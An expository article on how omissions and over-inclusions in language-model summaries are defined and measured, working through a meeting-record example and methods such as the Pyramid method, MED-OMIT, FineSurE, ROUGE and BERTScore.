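# Omission and over-inclusion in language-model summaries, and how coverage and focus are measured

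## What it means to omit or over-include

A summary is a short text used in place of a longer one, its source. Computer scientists have tried to automate summarization since the 1950s, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it common. These models now summarize meetings, medical records, support calls and research papers, often for people who will never read the source.

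An omission is an important fact in the source that the summary fails to convey. Over-inclusion is material that is true to the source but not important enough to be in the summary. Both differ from hallucination, the best-known fault in language-model summaries, which is a statement that the source does not support. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes all three in language models' summaries of meetings, though it calls over-inclusions "irrelevancies". Research has mostly focused on hallucinations, but clinicians who reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations, in an evaluation that Lin, Welch and colleagues cite in *OmitEHR* (2026).

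Hallucinations lower a summary's faithfulness, which is whether the source supports what the summary contains. Omissions lower its coverage, the share of the important facts that it conveys. Over-inclusion lowers its focus, the share of its content that is important. This use of "coverage" and "focus" follows *FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020), a framework for scoring summaries. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) and *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) call much the same measures "completeness" and "conciseness".

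### A meeting record and two summaries

Suppose the record of a meeting holds ten facts, and four of them are key:

- The budget falls by 15%.
- The launch moves to June.
- The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes.
- Priya runs the test.

The other six are minor: the meeting started late, people liked the new logo, and so on. Now take two summaries of this record.

- Summary 1: "The budget falls by 15%. The launch moves to June. Priya runs the safety test."
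- Summary 2: "The meeting started ten minutes late. The budget falls by 15%. People liked the new logo. The launch moves to June. The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes. Priya runs the test. The next meeting is in Room 4."

Summary 1 is quick to read but leaves out the condition. An events manager who relies on it might pay a non-refundable deposit on a hall for June. The summary mentions Priya's test, but a reader who doesn't know that the launch depends on it will probably assume it's routine. Nothing in the summary gives that reader a reason to check the record.

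Summary 2 contains everything the events manager needs. It takes longer to read, and someone who skims may miss the fifth sentence. The extra reading is trivial in a text this short, but few people would finish a summary of a forty-page record written the same way. Still, a reader can skip a sentence about a logo, but reading Summary 1 more carefully won't recover the condition it omits.

Over-inclusion can bias readers as well as waste their time. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), which collects definitions of slanted reporting, treats adding unnecessary background details as bias when they are likely to steer a reader's emotions or moral judgment. A sentence noting that Priya arrived late would match the record but be irrelevant to the launch, and it might well affect how the reader judges her test results.

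### Precision and recall

Focus and coverage adapt precision and recall, two older measures from the study of search engines. Suppose an email archive holds 20 messages about a contract, and a search returns 10 messages, 8 of them about the contract. Precision is the fraction of the results that are relevant, here 8 out of 10. Recall is the fraction of the relevant messages that the search found, here 8 out of 20. Either is easy to maximize alone. A search that returns the whole archive has perfect recall but very low precision, and a search that returns a single correct message has perfect precision but a recall of only 5%.

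Coverage and focus are like recall and precision in search, with facts as the results. Coverage is the share of the facts that matter that the summary includes, and focus is the share of the summary's content that matters. Summary 1 falls short on coverage and Summary 2 on focus, and how far each falls short depends on the scoring rule.

"Relevant" here means relevant to what somebody wants to know, and a text can match the words of a query without being relevant in this sense. A University of Cambridge lecture on search gives the example of a text about a speech on wine and drunk driving, which is an excellent match for the words of a query but is unrelated to what the searcher wants to know.

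### Repetition and length

Koto and colleagues illustrate the two measures with an ideal summary that contains three pieces of information, A, B and C. A summary with A, B, C, D and E has good coverage but bad focus. One with D, E and F is bad on both. One that contains only A, stated twice, has good focus but bad coverage.

The summary in that last case repeats itself, but it is still focused in this sense because both of its sentences carry important content. Repetition is a separate fault, which *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (Peyrard, 2018) defines as redundancy. Redundancy is lowest when each piece of information appears in the summary exactly once.

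The word "conciseness" blurs these distinctions, which is a good reason to avoid it. For Song and colleagues it means keeping out information beyond the key facts, in other words focus. The instructions for human raters in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) define it as the avoidance of "unnecessary repetition and verbosity", and give the lowest score to summaries that are either highly repetitive or full of irrelevant padding, so one number covers two faults. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) uses the word for length alone:

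Conciseness = 1 − (tokens in the summary ÷ tokens in the conversation)

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. This formula gives two summaries of equal length the same score even if one consists of key facts and the other of remarks about the logo, and it gives an empty summary a perfect 1. It therefore doesn't measure focus, though it is a sensible way to track how much reading a tool saves its users.

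### How true sentences mislead

A faithfulness check takes each sentence in the summary and marks whether the source supports it. All three sentences in Summary 1 pass, as do all seven in Summary 2. Because the check never starts from the source and looks for its facts in the summary, it cannot detect that a key fact is missing. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out more generally in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a source may support everything in a summary that lacks a decision, quantity or condition on which the source's meaning depends.

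The missing condition misleads, even though each sentence is true, because readers assume that a summary contains anything that would change what they do next. When they see no condition, they conclude that there is none. "The launch moves to June" appears in both the record and Summary 1, but someone who has read only Summary 1 wouldn't know that the plan depends on a test and would think the date is settled.

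In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this gap to define when a news preview is misleading. A preview is the headline and picture that people see on social media before they click. A language model writes down what a reader would gather from the preview alone, then from the full article. If the difference substantially changes what the event seems to be or to imply, the preview counts as misleading, even if it is accurate. In one of their examples, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article stresses public concern that aggressive operations are hitting ordinary immigrants. Three human annotators checked the model-made labels and mostly agreed with them (accuracy was above 94%). Summary 1 is misleading by this test, but Summary 2 is not.

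A summary can mislead even if all its text is copied from the source. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had annotators examine 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems that only copy sentences or parts of sentences from an article. The annotators found problems that could mislead readers in 30% of the summaries. Many of these were broken links between sentences, such as a "he" with nobody to refer to. But 4.9% of the summaries had no such defect and misled in other ways, such as through a biased selection of facts. One could leave readers believing that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest. These systems predate today's language models, but a biased selection of facts can mislead whether a system copies the source or rephrases it.

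Language models can drop the conditions that limit a finding when they summarize scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim: a claim about a specific or counted group becomes a claim about a whole category, a past-tense result becomes a present-tense truth, or a finding becomes a recommendation. On medical articles, the odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by experts. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may have changed.

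Cases like these sit on the border between omission and hallucination. If a summary drops "in this trial" from a sentence, that sentence may claim more than the source does. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same problem in clinicians' notes, where "i think you've got a little contusion" in the transcript became a definite diagnosis. A workable rule is to call the summary unfaithful if any remaining sentence claims something the source does not, and to call the fault an omission if they all still hold. Under this rule, the fault in Summary 1 is narrowly an omission. If the summary had contained "The launch will go ahead in June", a strict checker could have rejected that sentence.

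### Nothing to point at

If Summary 1 put the budget cut at 50%, a checker could quickly compare that figure with the record. The missing condition can't be checked this way because, as Karkehabadi and colleagues write, missing information "leaves no output span to inspect".

Lin and colleagues split the search for an omission into judging whether a fact belongs in the summary and whether the summary lacks it. To judge whether a fact belongs, a checker has to go through the source, which is usually far longer than the summary. Their data from 5,000 hospital admissions contain 2.9 million sentences of notes, or about 580 per admission.

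The second judgment requires interpretation, although it sounds mechanical. Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians to sort 300 sentences from patient records by whether a summary stated them directly, reflected them indirectly or did not contain them. The clinicians' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.647, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They could differ because a summary can convey a point only in part, as "the June launch depends on Priya" does with the condition about the safety test.

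Fox and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried to create omissions on purpose. They made 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 passed a check. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared in another form or the note no longer read naturally.

LLM judges, which are language models prompted to assess another model's output, now do much of this checking. Fox and colleagues suspect that the open question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing concrete to check, and their tests of such judges support this.

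### Important to whom

Summary 1 lacks seven of the record's ten facts, but only one of those absences is an omission, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Fox and colleagues accept this for medical notes, where a concise note can rightly drop facts that came up in the consultation. Whether a missing fact counts as an omission therefore depends on how important it is, which researchers call its salience. The source alone does not determine which facts are salient.

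Karen Spärck Jones argued in *Automatic summarising* (1998) that the most important factors in summarizing are the situation, audience and use the summary is meant for, and complained that people who build summarizing systems often fail to state them. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, give the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may want its methods and statistics, while a family doctor may want its implications for patients. A completely faithful summary can suit one of them but not meet the other's needs. Cachola and colleagues therefore define precision and recall relative to a particular reader, and they expect two readers with different backgrounds to disagree about the same summary.

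In the meeting example, the finance director needs the budget figure and may not care who runs the test. A colleague in the safety team needs to know who runs the test and may not care about the budget. Whether including a sentence is an over-inclusion, or leaving it out is an omission, can therefore depend on the reader.

Peyrard puts a formula to part of this. Let *d* stand for how prominent a piece of information is in the source, and *k* for how familiar the reader already is with it. Its importance is then proportional to

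$$\frac{d^{\alpha}}{k^{\beta}}$$

where α and β set how much weight prominence and novelty get. Take both as 1, and suppose that the record gives equal prominence to the budget cut and to the condition on the launch. If the finance director proposed the cut, and so has a *k* of 0.2 for it against 0.05 for the condition, the condition is four times as important to that reader. The formula is tidy, but someone still has to supply the values of *k*, and in practice a summarizing system rarely knows what its reader knows.

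Researchers who want to score summaries first have to decide what a good summary of the source should contain, and they mostly do this in one of two ways. Some score summaries against a reference summary, usually written by a person. Others list key facts, each a short statement of one piece of information the summary should include, like the four in the meeting example. Song and colleagues think people are best suited to write these lists because they understand what matters most in a field such as medicine or sales.

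Both standards can contain errors. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the collection that supplied 53 of the notes, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. A summary that matched one of these references perfectly would have the same gaps.

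## Deciding which facts a summary should contain

In the meeting example, the key facts were given. For a real source, someone has to choose them, and the easiest way is to take them from a summary that a person has already written. The annotation guidelines in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of automatic meeting minutes, state that the human-written minute "defines what was worth recording". Under these guidelines, a fact is not salient if the minute doesn't cover its subject.

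That relies heavily on one minute-taker. If they forgot to record that the June launch depends on a safety test, a summary would score lower on focus for mentioning the condition and lose no coverage for omitting it.

### Counting how many people include a fact

Different people put different facts in their summaries of the same text, and the same person may choose differently on another day. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method, which uses this variation to weight each piece of information by the number of human summaries that contain it.

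*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) sets out the procedure. Annotators compare several summaries of the same source and mark the passages that express the same information, even if the wording differs. Each piece of information is a content unit, no longer than a clause, and its weight is the number of summaries that include it. In one set of six summaries about a case of industrial espionage, all six included Jose Ignacio Lopez's move from General Motors to Volkswagen, which has a weight of 6. Only three gave the date, March 1993, which has a weight of 3. The units form a pyramid because few appear in every summary and many appear in only one.

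Suppose five people summarize the meeting record, with these results:

| Fact | Weight (summaries that contain it) |
|---|---|
| The budget falls by 15% | 5 |
| The launch moves to June | 5 |
| The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes | 4 |
| Priya runs the test | 3 |
| The next meeting is in Room 4 | 2 |
| People liked the new logo | 1 |

None of the five summaries includes the late start, so its weight is 0. The weights add up to 20, an average of four facts per summary.

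Summary 1 has the budget, the June date and Priya, for a total of 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. Nenkova and colleagues turn such a total into a score in two ways:

- The original score divides it by the best total possible with the same number of facts. For three facts that is 5 + 5 + 4 = 14, so Summary 1 scores 0.93.
- The modified score divides it by the best total possible at the average length of the human summaries. For four facts that is 17, so Summary 1 scores 0.76.

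They liken the original score to precision and the modified score to recall, so the two are rough measures of focus and coverage.

Summary 2 collects all 20 points. Its original score is a perfect 1, despite the logo and the room number, because no other choice of seven facts would have scored higher. Its modified score is 20 ÷ 17, or 1.18. (Scores above 1 are possible in theory, but Nenkova and colleagues report that they never happen in practice.) Neither score penalizes the padding, partly because the example is tiny. Six of the pyramids from a 2005 evaluation held between 88 and 171 units each, and with so many to choose from, a summary that includes a sentence about a logo leaves out a unit with more weight. Even so, the original score measures how well a summary uses its length, and a summary that is far too long can still score well.

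A single human summary is an unstable standard. The same text could score about 0.3 or almost 0.8, depending on who wrote the human summary. Nenkova and colleagues compared pairs of summaries using pyramids built from different numbers of human summaries, and treated the result from nine writers as correct. The result was wrong 35% of the time with one writer and 10% with five. They recommend using four or five writers. Their test used 100-word summaries of three sets of news articles, so longer or messier sources may need more writers.

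The deeper problem is that a weight counts the writers who mentioned a fact, which is only a proxy for how much the fact matters. If four of the five writers had assumed the safety test was routine and left the condition out, it would weigh 1, the same as the logo. Adding writers won't help if most make the same assumption.

In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the source itself, scoring each clause of a document from 0 to 5 by how many of five summaries use it. They also tested whether language models could identify the important clauses without the summaries. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each picked the most important clauses directly, their lists overlapped with an F1 of 0.464. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 when two lists are identical.) When the models instead marked the clauses that contributed to a given summary,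 F1 rose to 0.716. Giving the models one worked example narrowed the gap, raising F1 to 0.638 for picking clauses directly and 0.767 for matching them to a summary.

Ai and colleagues conclude that matching against summaries is the more stable method. They are right, but it is also an easier task, because whoever wrote the summary has already decided what matters. The choice of summaries then becomes the source of disagreement, so Ai and colleagues use five.

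### Errors in the reference

Pooling several summaries evens out differences in taste but does less to correct mistakes. Fox and colleagues' audit of 98 clinician notes suggests that mistakes are common. They counted a discrepancy as material if it could change how someone understands or manages the patient's case. The 53 notes from PriMock57, a collection of British consultations with actors as patients, averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each. The 45 from ACI-Bench, a collection of simulated American visits, averaged 7.1.

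These figures should be discounted somewhat, because a single model did the auditing, to a strict standard, and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design. The clinician may have reasonably left out some of the "missing" facts, in which case the audit has found a difference of opinion about which facts matter. But terseness doesn't explain the other discrepancies, which are errors, unsupported statements and tentative remarks that the note presents as certain. Without the missing facts, the counts are still about 4.8 and 3.0 material discrepancies per note.

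A reference summary can also be worse than the summaries it is used to judge. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, human-written summaries of conversations scored well below those from the leading models, and below even those from the weakest small model. When a model's summary improves on such a reference, it loses points wherever the two differ.

### Grading importance with and without a rubric

Fox and colleagues used a model's list of the facts in each transcript as their standard, instead of the reference notes. In a test on consultations that already had human-written lists, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts. But its lists were long, averaging 42.4 required facts per consultation against 24.1 in the human-written ones. A further pass to separate core facts from context brought the averages down to between 24.8 and 32.6, depending on the collection. The model also found 13 core facts,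 across 7 of 30 consultations, that the people who wrote the shorter lists had overlooked.

When the list of facts is long, it also matters how important each one is, and models judge this inconsistently. Fox and colleagues had two models grade 171 details from consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.177.

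Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen anyway:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026), a pilot study in which people marked the salient clauses in documents, found that about 90% of clauses are not salient. Two annotators who each marked a random tenth of the clauses would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa would be 0. In the test by Fox and colleagues, the reported figures imply chance agreement of about 59%, so 66% is a small improvement.

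When the two models disagreed, the same one usually gave the higher grade. It graded as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting. The two may therefore have ranked the details similarly but set different thresholds for "critical".

Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric for graders. A detail is critical if getting it wrong would plausibly lead the next clinician to do something different, or would remove a safety net, such as a warning about when to come back. It is supporting if the error would only weaken the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. For example, a drug allergy is critical, while the fact that a patient lives alone is usually supporting. With this rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.662.

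The rubric probably accounts for most of the rise in kappa from 0.177 to 0.662, because kappa was still 0.50 to 0.56 when Fox and colleagues used the rubric in the original, harder set-up. The graders and the number of details also changed. The first pair of graders were successive generations of one model family and graded 171 details, while the second pair came from different families and graded 683.

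The rubric also changed the grades. On 472 of the details, one model family rated 64% as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. High agreement means the graders are applying the same rule, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is a good one. The best outside evidence comes from a clinician with no part in the study, who applied the rubric to 12 findings and gave the same grade on 9, with the other 3 one grade apart. This is encouraging, but 12 findings is a small sample.

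### What models keep and what they rate as important

Another approach is to see what a model drops as its summaries get shorter. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarize documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, assuming that the models would drop the least important material first.

To track which information summaries kept as they got shorter, the researchers wrote questions that documents of a given type usually answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" A model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into small claims. Another model then checked what fraction of those claims each summary supported. A question ranks higher if shorter summaries still answer it. For medical trials, even ten-word summaries included the subject of the study and the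 condition being treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of a hundred words or more.

Trienes and colleagues also asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5, and had 18 experts do the same. They report these average correlations:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A model's summaries, across repeated runs | 0.98 |
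| A model's ratings, across repeated runs | 0.45 |
| A model's ratings and its own summaries | 0.33 |
| Models' ratings and experts' ratings | 0.32 |
| Models' summaries and experts' ratings | 0.24 |

A model's ratings are a poor guide to what its summaries will contain, and neither the ratings nor the summaries closely match the experts' ratings. For example, all three physicians gave 5 out of 5 to the question of which significant statistical results a trial reported. The models' ratings for it averaged 4.0, but its priority in their summaries, converted to the same scale, was only 2.5.

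Two of the figures in the table are less informative than they look. A baseline that picked sentences at random scored 0.92 for consistency across runs, so much of the 0.98 comes from averaging over many documents. A stricter check on individual claims put agreement between runs of the same model at roughly 0.75 to 0.8. The random baseline also correlated with the experts at 0.22, almost as well as the models' summaries did. One rating per question for a whole type of document is probably too coarse to show how well the models choose, though it's possible that they choose little better than chance by the experts' standards.

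The experts didn't always agree with each other either. The average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical trials, but only 0.26 for the related-work sections of computing papers and 0.16 for discussions in astrophysics. The astrophysics experts agreed too little for any model to match them as a group. Meetings and trials have firmer conventions about what belongs in a summary, but the models' correlation with the experts was weak there too. Trienes and colleagues add that the ratings reflect what people think is important, which may differ from what they would write.

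The 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones gave ratings closer to their own summaries, so the gap may have narrowed. But Ai and colleagues found low agreement between two 2026 models, which suggests that the gap hasn't closed. Some evidence also indicates that models pick up what readers value. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) uses passages that readers marked without being told to, and reports that an old method based on word frequency recovers only half as much as a language model does.

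### Weighting a fact by its effect on a diagnosis

How many people mention a fact, or how long a model keeps it, is indirect evidence of what would happen if a summary omitted it. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) tries to estimate the consequences more directly. It uses conversations between patients and clinicians as sources, and the summary is the part of the medical note that covers the patient's history. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation and identifies those the summary omits. It also produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of up to ten conditions that the patient might have.

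Each fact gets an importance score *i* of 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. GPT-4 also groups together the facts that support or count against a given condition through the same bodily mechanism. A fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness score *u* of 1/*n*, and it can belong to several groups. The penalty for omitting the fact *f* is the largest of these scores:

$$w_f = \max(i_f, u_f^0, \ldots, u_f^k)$$

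The summary's total penalty is the sum over everything it omits.

Under MED-OMIT, leaving out the fact that a patient likes iceberg lettuce would normally carry a penalty of 0.1. But if it is the only fact in the conversation that points to a *Listeria* infection, which people can catch from food, it is in a group by itself and the penalty is 1. MED-OMIT can therefore give its highest weight to a detail that hardly anyone would think to include, while the Pyramid method would give that detail a low weight or none.

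Schumacher and colleagues argue that omitting one of several related facts does less harm, because a doctor who reads about a patient's fever and chills can still infer inflammation without knowing about the headache. But the formula takes a maximum, so uniqueness can only raise the penalty, and the penalty for omitting a critical fact is 1 even if many other facts support the same inference.

The weights also depend on the simulated diagnosis. In one case the pipeline gave a patient's trip to the mountains of Vermont a weight of 0.1, but Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip might be critical if someone suspected Lyme disease. The trip can gain uniqueness only if GPT-4 lists Lyme disease as a possible diagnosis. If GPT-4 overlooks a condition, the facts that would have revealed it look unimportant, though their omission is perhaps what a doctor would most want to catch.

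Three doctors checked 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 on a fact's importance category 89.3% of the time and on whether the summary omitted it 80% of the time. Both figures include agreement that would occur by chance, which kappa corrects for. The form also showed the doctors GPT-4's answers to three of the four questions before they gave their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

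### Adapting the list to the type of text

Facts for a medical summary can be chosen by whether they bear on a diagnosis. News stories and meetings rarely involve a single decision like that, so in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) rely on what people usually include in summaries. Their benchmark, MSumBench, covers six types of text: news, medical literature, reports, booking conversations, meetings and interviews. For most of these, they read existing human summaries and noted which categories of information recurred. The categories for news include background and official statements, while those for booking conversations include price and schedule.

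GPT-4o then proposes key facts from each source and assigns them to categories, and the pipeline discards any that don't fit any category. Three models vote on whether each remaining fact is useful for a summary, consistent with the source and in one of the categories. Two specialists preferred the resulting lists 75% of the time over lists from an earlier benchmark that used the same criteria for every type of text. The specialists' agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.48).

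The categories alone do not determine which facts a summary should contain. For meetings, they are opinions, reports, decisions, proposals and factual information. "The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes" is a decision and "people liked the new logo" is an opinion, so both qualify, and the three models must judge which is useful. Because the categories come from human summaries, the key facts will also lack anything that the writers of those summaries habitually leave out.

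### A general standard or a stated need

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their lists ignore differences in purpose within one type of text. Cachola and colleagues score a summary for a particular reader, pairing that reader's question with a "persona", a description of the reader's role and expertise. They reason that people seldom include all of these details in a question, but that the details change slowly enough to write down once and reuse.

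A model uses the persona and the source to list what this reader needs to know. The summary's coverage for that reader ("persona recall") is the share of the list it contains, and its focus ("persona precision") is the share of its facts that are relevant to the reader. Cachola and colleagues had 20 volunteers ask questions from their own work and rank the answers. They expect readers to disagree, so they did not measure agreement among the volunteers.

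Focus for a particular reader is hard to measure. Cachola and colleagues added up to five sentences from unrelated documents to each summary, which should lower its focus for any reader, but persona precision did not reliably fall when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge. A model also has to guess the reader's needs from a short description, and Trienes and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that its guesses will match a specialist's choices.

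Evaluators can specify what a summary is for and still pool several people's judgments about what it should contain. In the 2005 evaluation that used the Pyramid method, summaries had to answer a specific request, such as to explain the espionage case involving General Motors and Volkswagen and identify the charges and the people involved. The weights therefore reflected what several writers thought was important for that request. The rubric of Fox and colleagues similarly defines importance by what the next clinician would do. When the use is known, the best available option seems to be to state who will read the summary and what they have to decide, then have several people choose the facts.

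A general list is still more practical for comparing summarizers that will serve many different readers, and it needs to be made only once per source. But the choice of list can change the scores a lot. Summary 1 has a coverage of 3/4 and a focus of 3/3 when scored against the four key facts in the meeting record. An events manager deciding whether to pay a deposit needs only the June date and the condition attached to it. For that reader, the same three sentences have a coverage of 1/2 and a focus of 1/3.

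## How coverage and focus are calculated

Once evaluators have a reference summary or a list of key facts, they must work out how much of it a given summary contains. The hard part is recognizing reworded facts, because two writers rarely put a fact the same way.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, sidesteps the problem by counting words. It takes the sequences of *n* words that a summary shares with a reference summary and divides them in two ways:

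$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{shared sequences}}{\text{sequences in the reference}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{shared sequences}}{\text{sequences in the summary}}$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Recall is a rough measure of coverage, and precision is a rough measure of focus. Koto and colleagues surveyed 111 summarization papers from 2017 to 2020 and found that more than 95% used ROUGE. Most studies report only the F1 score, so readers can't tell whether recall or precision is low.

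Suppose the reference is "The budget falls by 15%", which has five words. Here are the ROUGE-1 scores of two possible summaries:

| Summary | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "Funding drops 15%." | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| "The budget rises by 15%." | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The first summary conveys the fact and the second contradicts it, but the second scores far higher. ROUGE-2 has the same problem, because the first summary shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference and scores 0, while the second shares two pairs out of four.

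Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026) give a similar example in *FactSim*. "The car is not good, it is not fast at all" means roughly the same as "The car is bad, it is slow", but ROUGE-1 scores it as closer to "The car is good, it is very fast". BERTScore, a newer measure that compares words by meaning, does the same.

The method was designed for summaries of product reviews, where the source is a collection of short opinions. GPT-4 reduces each text to facts, written as pairs such as (car, slow), and the method then finds the closest match to each pair in the other text. Coverage is the average similarity between each pair from the reviews and its best match in the summary. If six reviewers call the same tights perfect, that claim counts six times, much as in the Pyramid method.

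Anghinoni and Sanchez also compare in the other direction, from the summary to the reviews, and call the result consistency. This is precision measured against the whole source, which makes it a form of faithfulness rather than a measure of focus. A summary devoted to one reviewer's remark about the color would have perfect consistency, because the remark is in the source. Precision measures focus only when the summary is compared with a standard that contains just the important facts.

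### Comparing meanings

Koto and colleagues wanted measures that would recognize a paraphrase and keep coverage and focus apart. They define both relative to a reference summary. Applied to the example in which the ideal summary contains A, B and C, their definitions give these fractions:

| Summary | Coverage | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| A, A | 1/3 | 2/2 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 3/3 | 3/5 |
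| D, E, F | 0/3 | 0/3 |

Real summaries don't come divided into lettered pieces, so Koto and colleagues tested several ways of estimating these shares.

One method uses questions. To measure coverage, a model writes questions from the reference summary, and a second model answers each one twice, once from the reference and once from the summary being evaluated. The more closely the answers match, the higher the coverage. To measure focus, the first model writes the questions from the summary being evaluated instead. From Summary 2 in the meeting example, it might ask "What did people like?" If the reference doesn't mention the logo, it doesn't answer this question, so focus falls.

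BERTScore works with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token from its context. Tokens with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. If *R* is the set of token embeddings in the reference and *S* is the set in the summary, then:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\max_{s \in S} r \cdot s \qquad \text{focus} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max_{r \in R} r \cdot s$$

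The coverage formula takes each token in the reference, finds its closest match in the summary and averages the similarities. The focus formula starts from the summary's tokens instead. Koto and colleagues also tried both formulas on whole sentences, using a model that estimates how similar two sentences are.

To test these measures, they collected human ratings of 540 news summaries from two older systems. Online workers saw two texts and used a slider to rate how much of the information in the second was also in the first. For coverage the second text was the reference, and for focus it was the summary. The workers didn't know which of the two they were rating. These are the correlations between the measures and the human ratings, averaged over two collections of news articles and the two systems:

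| Measure | Coverage | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore, standard settings | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore, tuned settings | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The tuned version of BERTScore matched the ratings best for both coverage and focus. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own embeddings, and Koto and colleagues searched 19 models for the layers that worked best. They chose layer 4 of GPT-2 XL for coverage and layer 29 for focus. But they chose these layers using the same ratings they report results on, so the lead over ROUGE is probably somewhat inflated. With its standard settings, BERTScore did worse than ROUGE-1. Question answering also did worse than ROUGE-1, and it takes much more computing.

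ROUGE does surprisingly well here, given that paraphrasing can lower a summary's score even when the facts are the same. One likely reason is that news summaries reuse many of the article's words, so a summary that shares a fact with the reference often shares its wording too. ROUGE-1 also did better on the collection whose summaries copy more from the articles. Current language models rephrase freely, so there is less reason to trust ROUGE on their summaries.

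Scoring coverage and focus separately reveals differences that don't show up in ROUGE scores. Two models from 2020, BART and PEGASUS, had almost identical ROUGE scores on one of the news collections. On the new measures, PEGASUS was ahead by 3.4 points out of 100 on focus and by 1.3 on coverage.

### Matching key facts to sentences

FineSurE, the method of Song and colleagues, replaces these similarity scores with a checklist. It has three steps:

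1. **List the key facts.** Each is a short sentence that mentions at most two or three people or things. If nobody has written a list, a language model can split a reference summary into up to 16 key facts.
2. **Align them with the summary.** A language model receives the key facts and the summary's sentences, which are numbered. For each key fact, it decides whether a reader could infer the fact from the summary. If so, it gives the numbers of the relevant sentences.
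3. **Count the matches.**

Let *K* be the set of key facts, *S* the set of sentences in the summary and *E* the set of matched pairs (*k*, *s*). Then:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{k : (k,s) \in E\}|}{|K|} \qquad \text{focus} = \frac{|\{s : (k,s) \in E\}|}{|S|}$$

Coverage is the number of matched key facts divided by all key facts. Focus is the number of matched sentences divided by all sentences. The model doesn't have access to the source during alignment. A separate step checks each sentence against the source for faithfulness.

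For Summary 2 in the meeting example, the alignment looks like this:

| Sentence | Matching key fact |
|---|---|
| 1. The meeting started ten minutes late. | none |
| 2. The budget falls by 15%. | The budget falls by 15% |
| 3. People liked the new logo. | none |
| 4. The launch moves to June. | The launch moves to June |
| 5. The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes. | The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes |
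| 6. Priya runs the test. | Priya runs the test |
| 7. The next meeting is in Room 4. | none |

All four key facts have a match, so coverage is 4/4. Four of the seven sentences match a key fact, so focus is 4/7, or 57%. Summary 1 has a coverage of 3/4 and a focus of 3/3, as before.

Summary 1 would also get 3/4 if it included the condition and left out Priya's name instead. That omission would be much less serious, but the formula gives every key fact the same weight. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which applies the same formulas to a wider range of texts, lists this equal weighting among its limitations.

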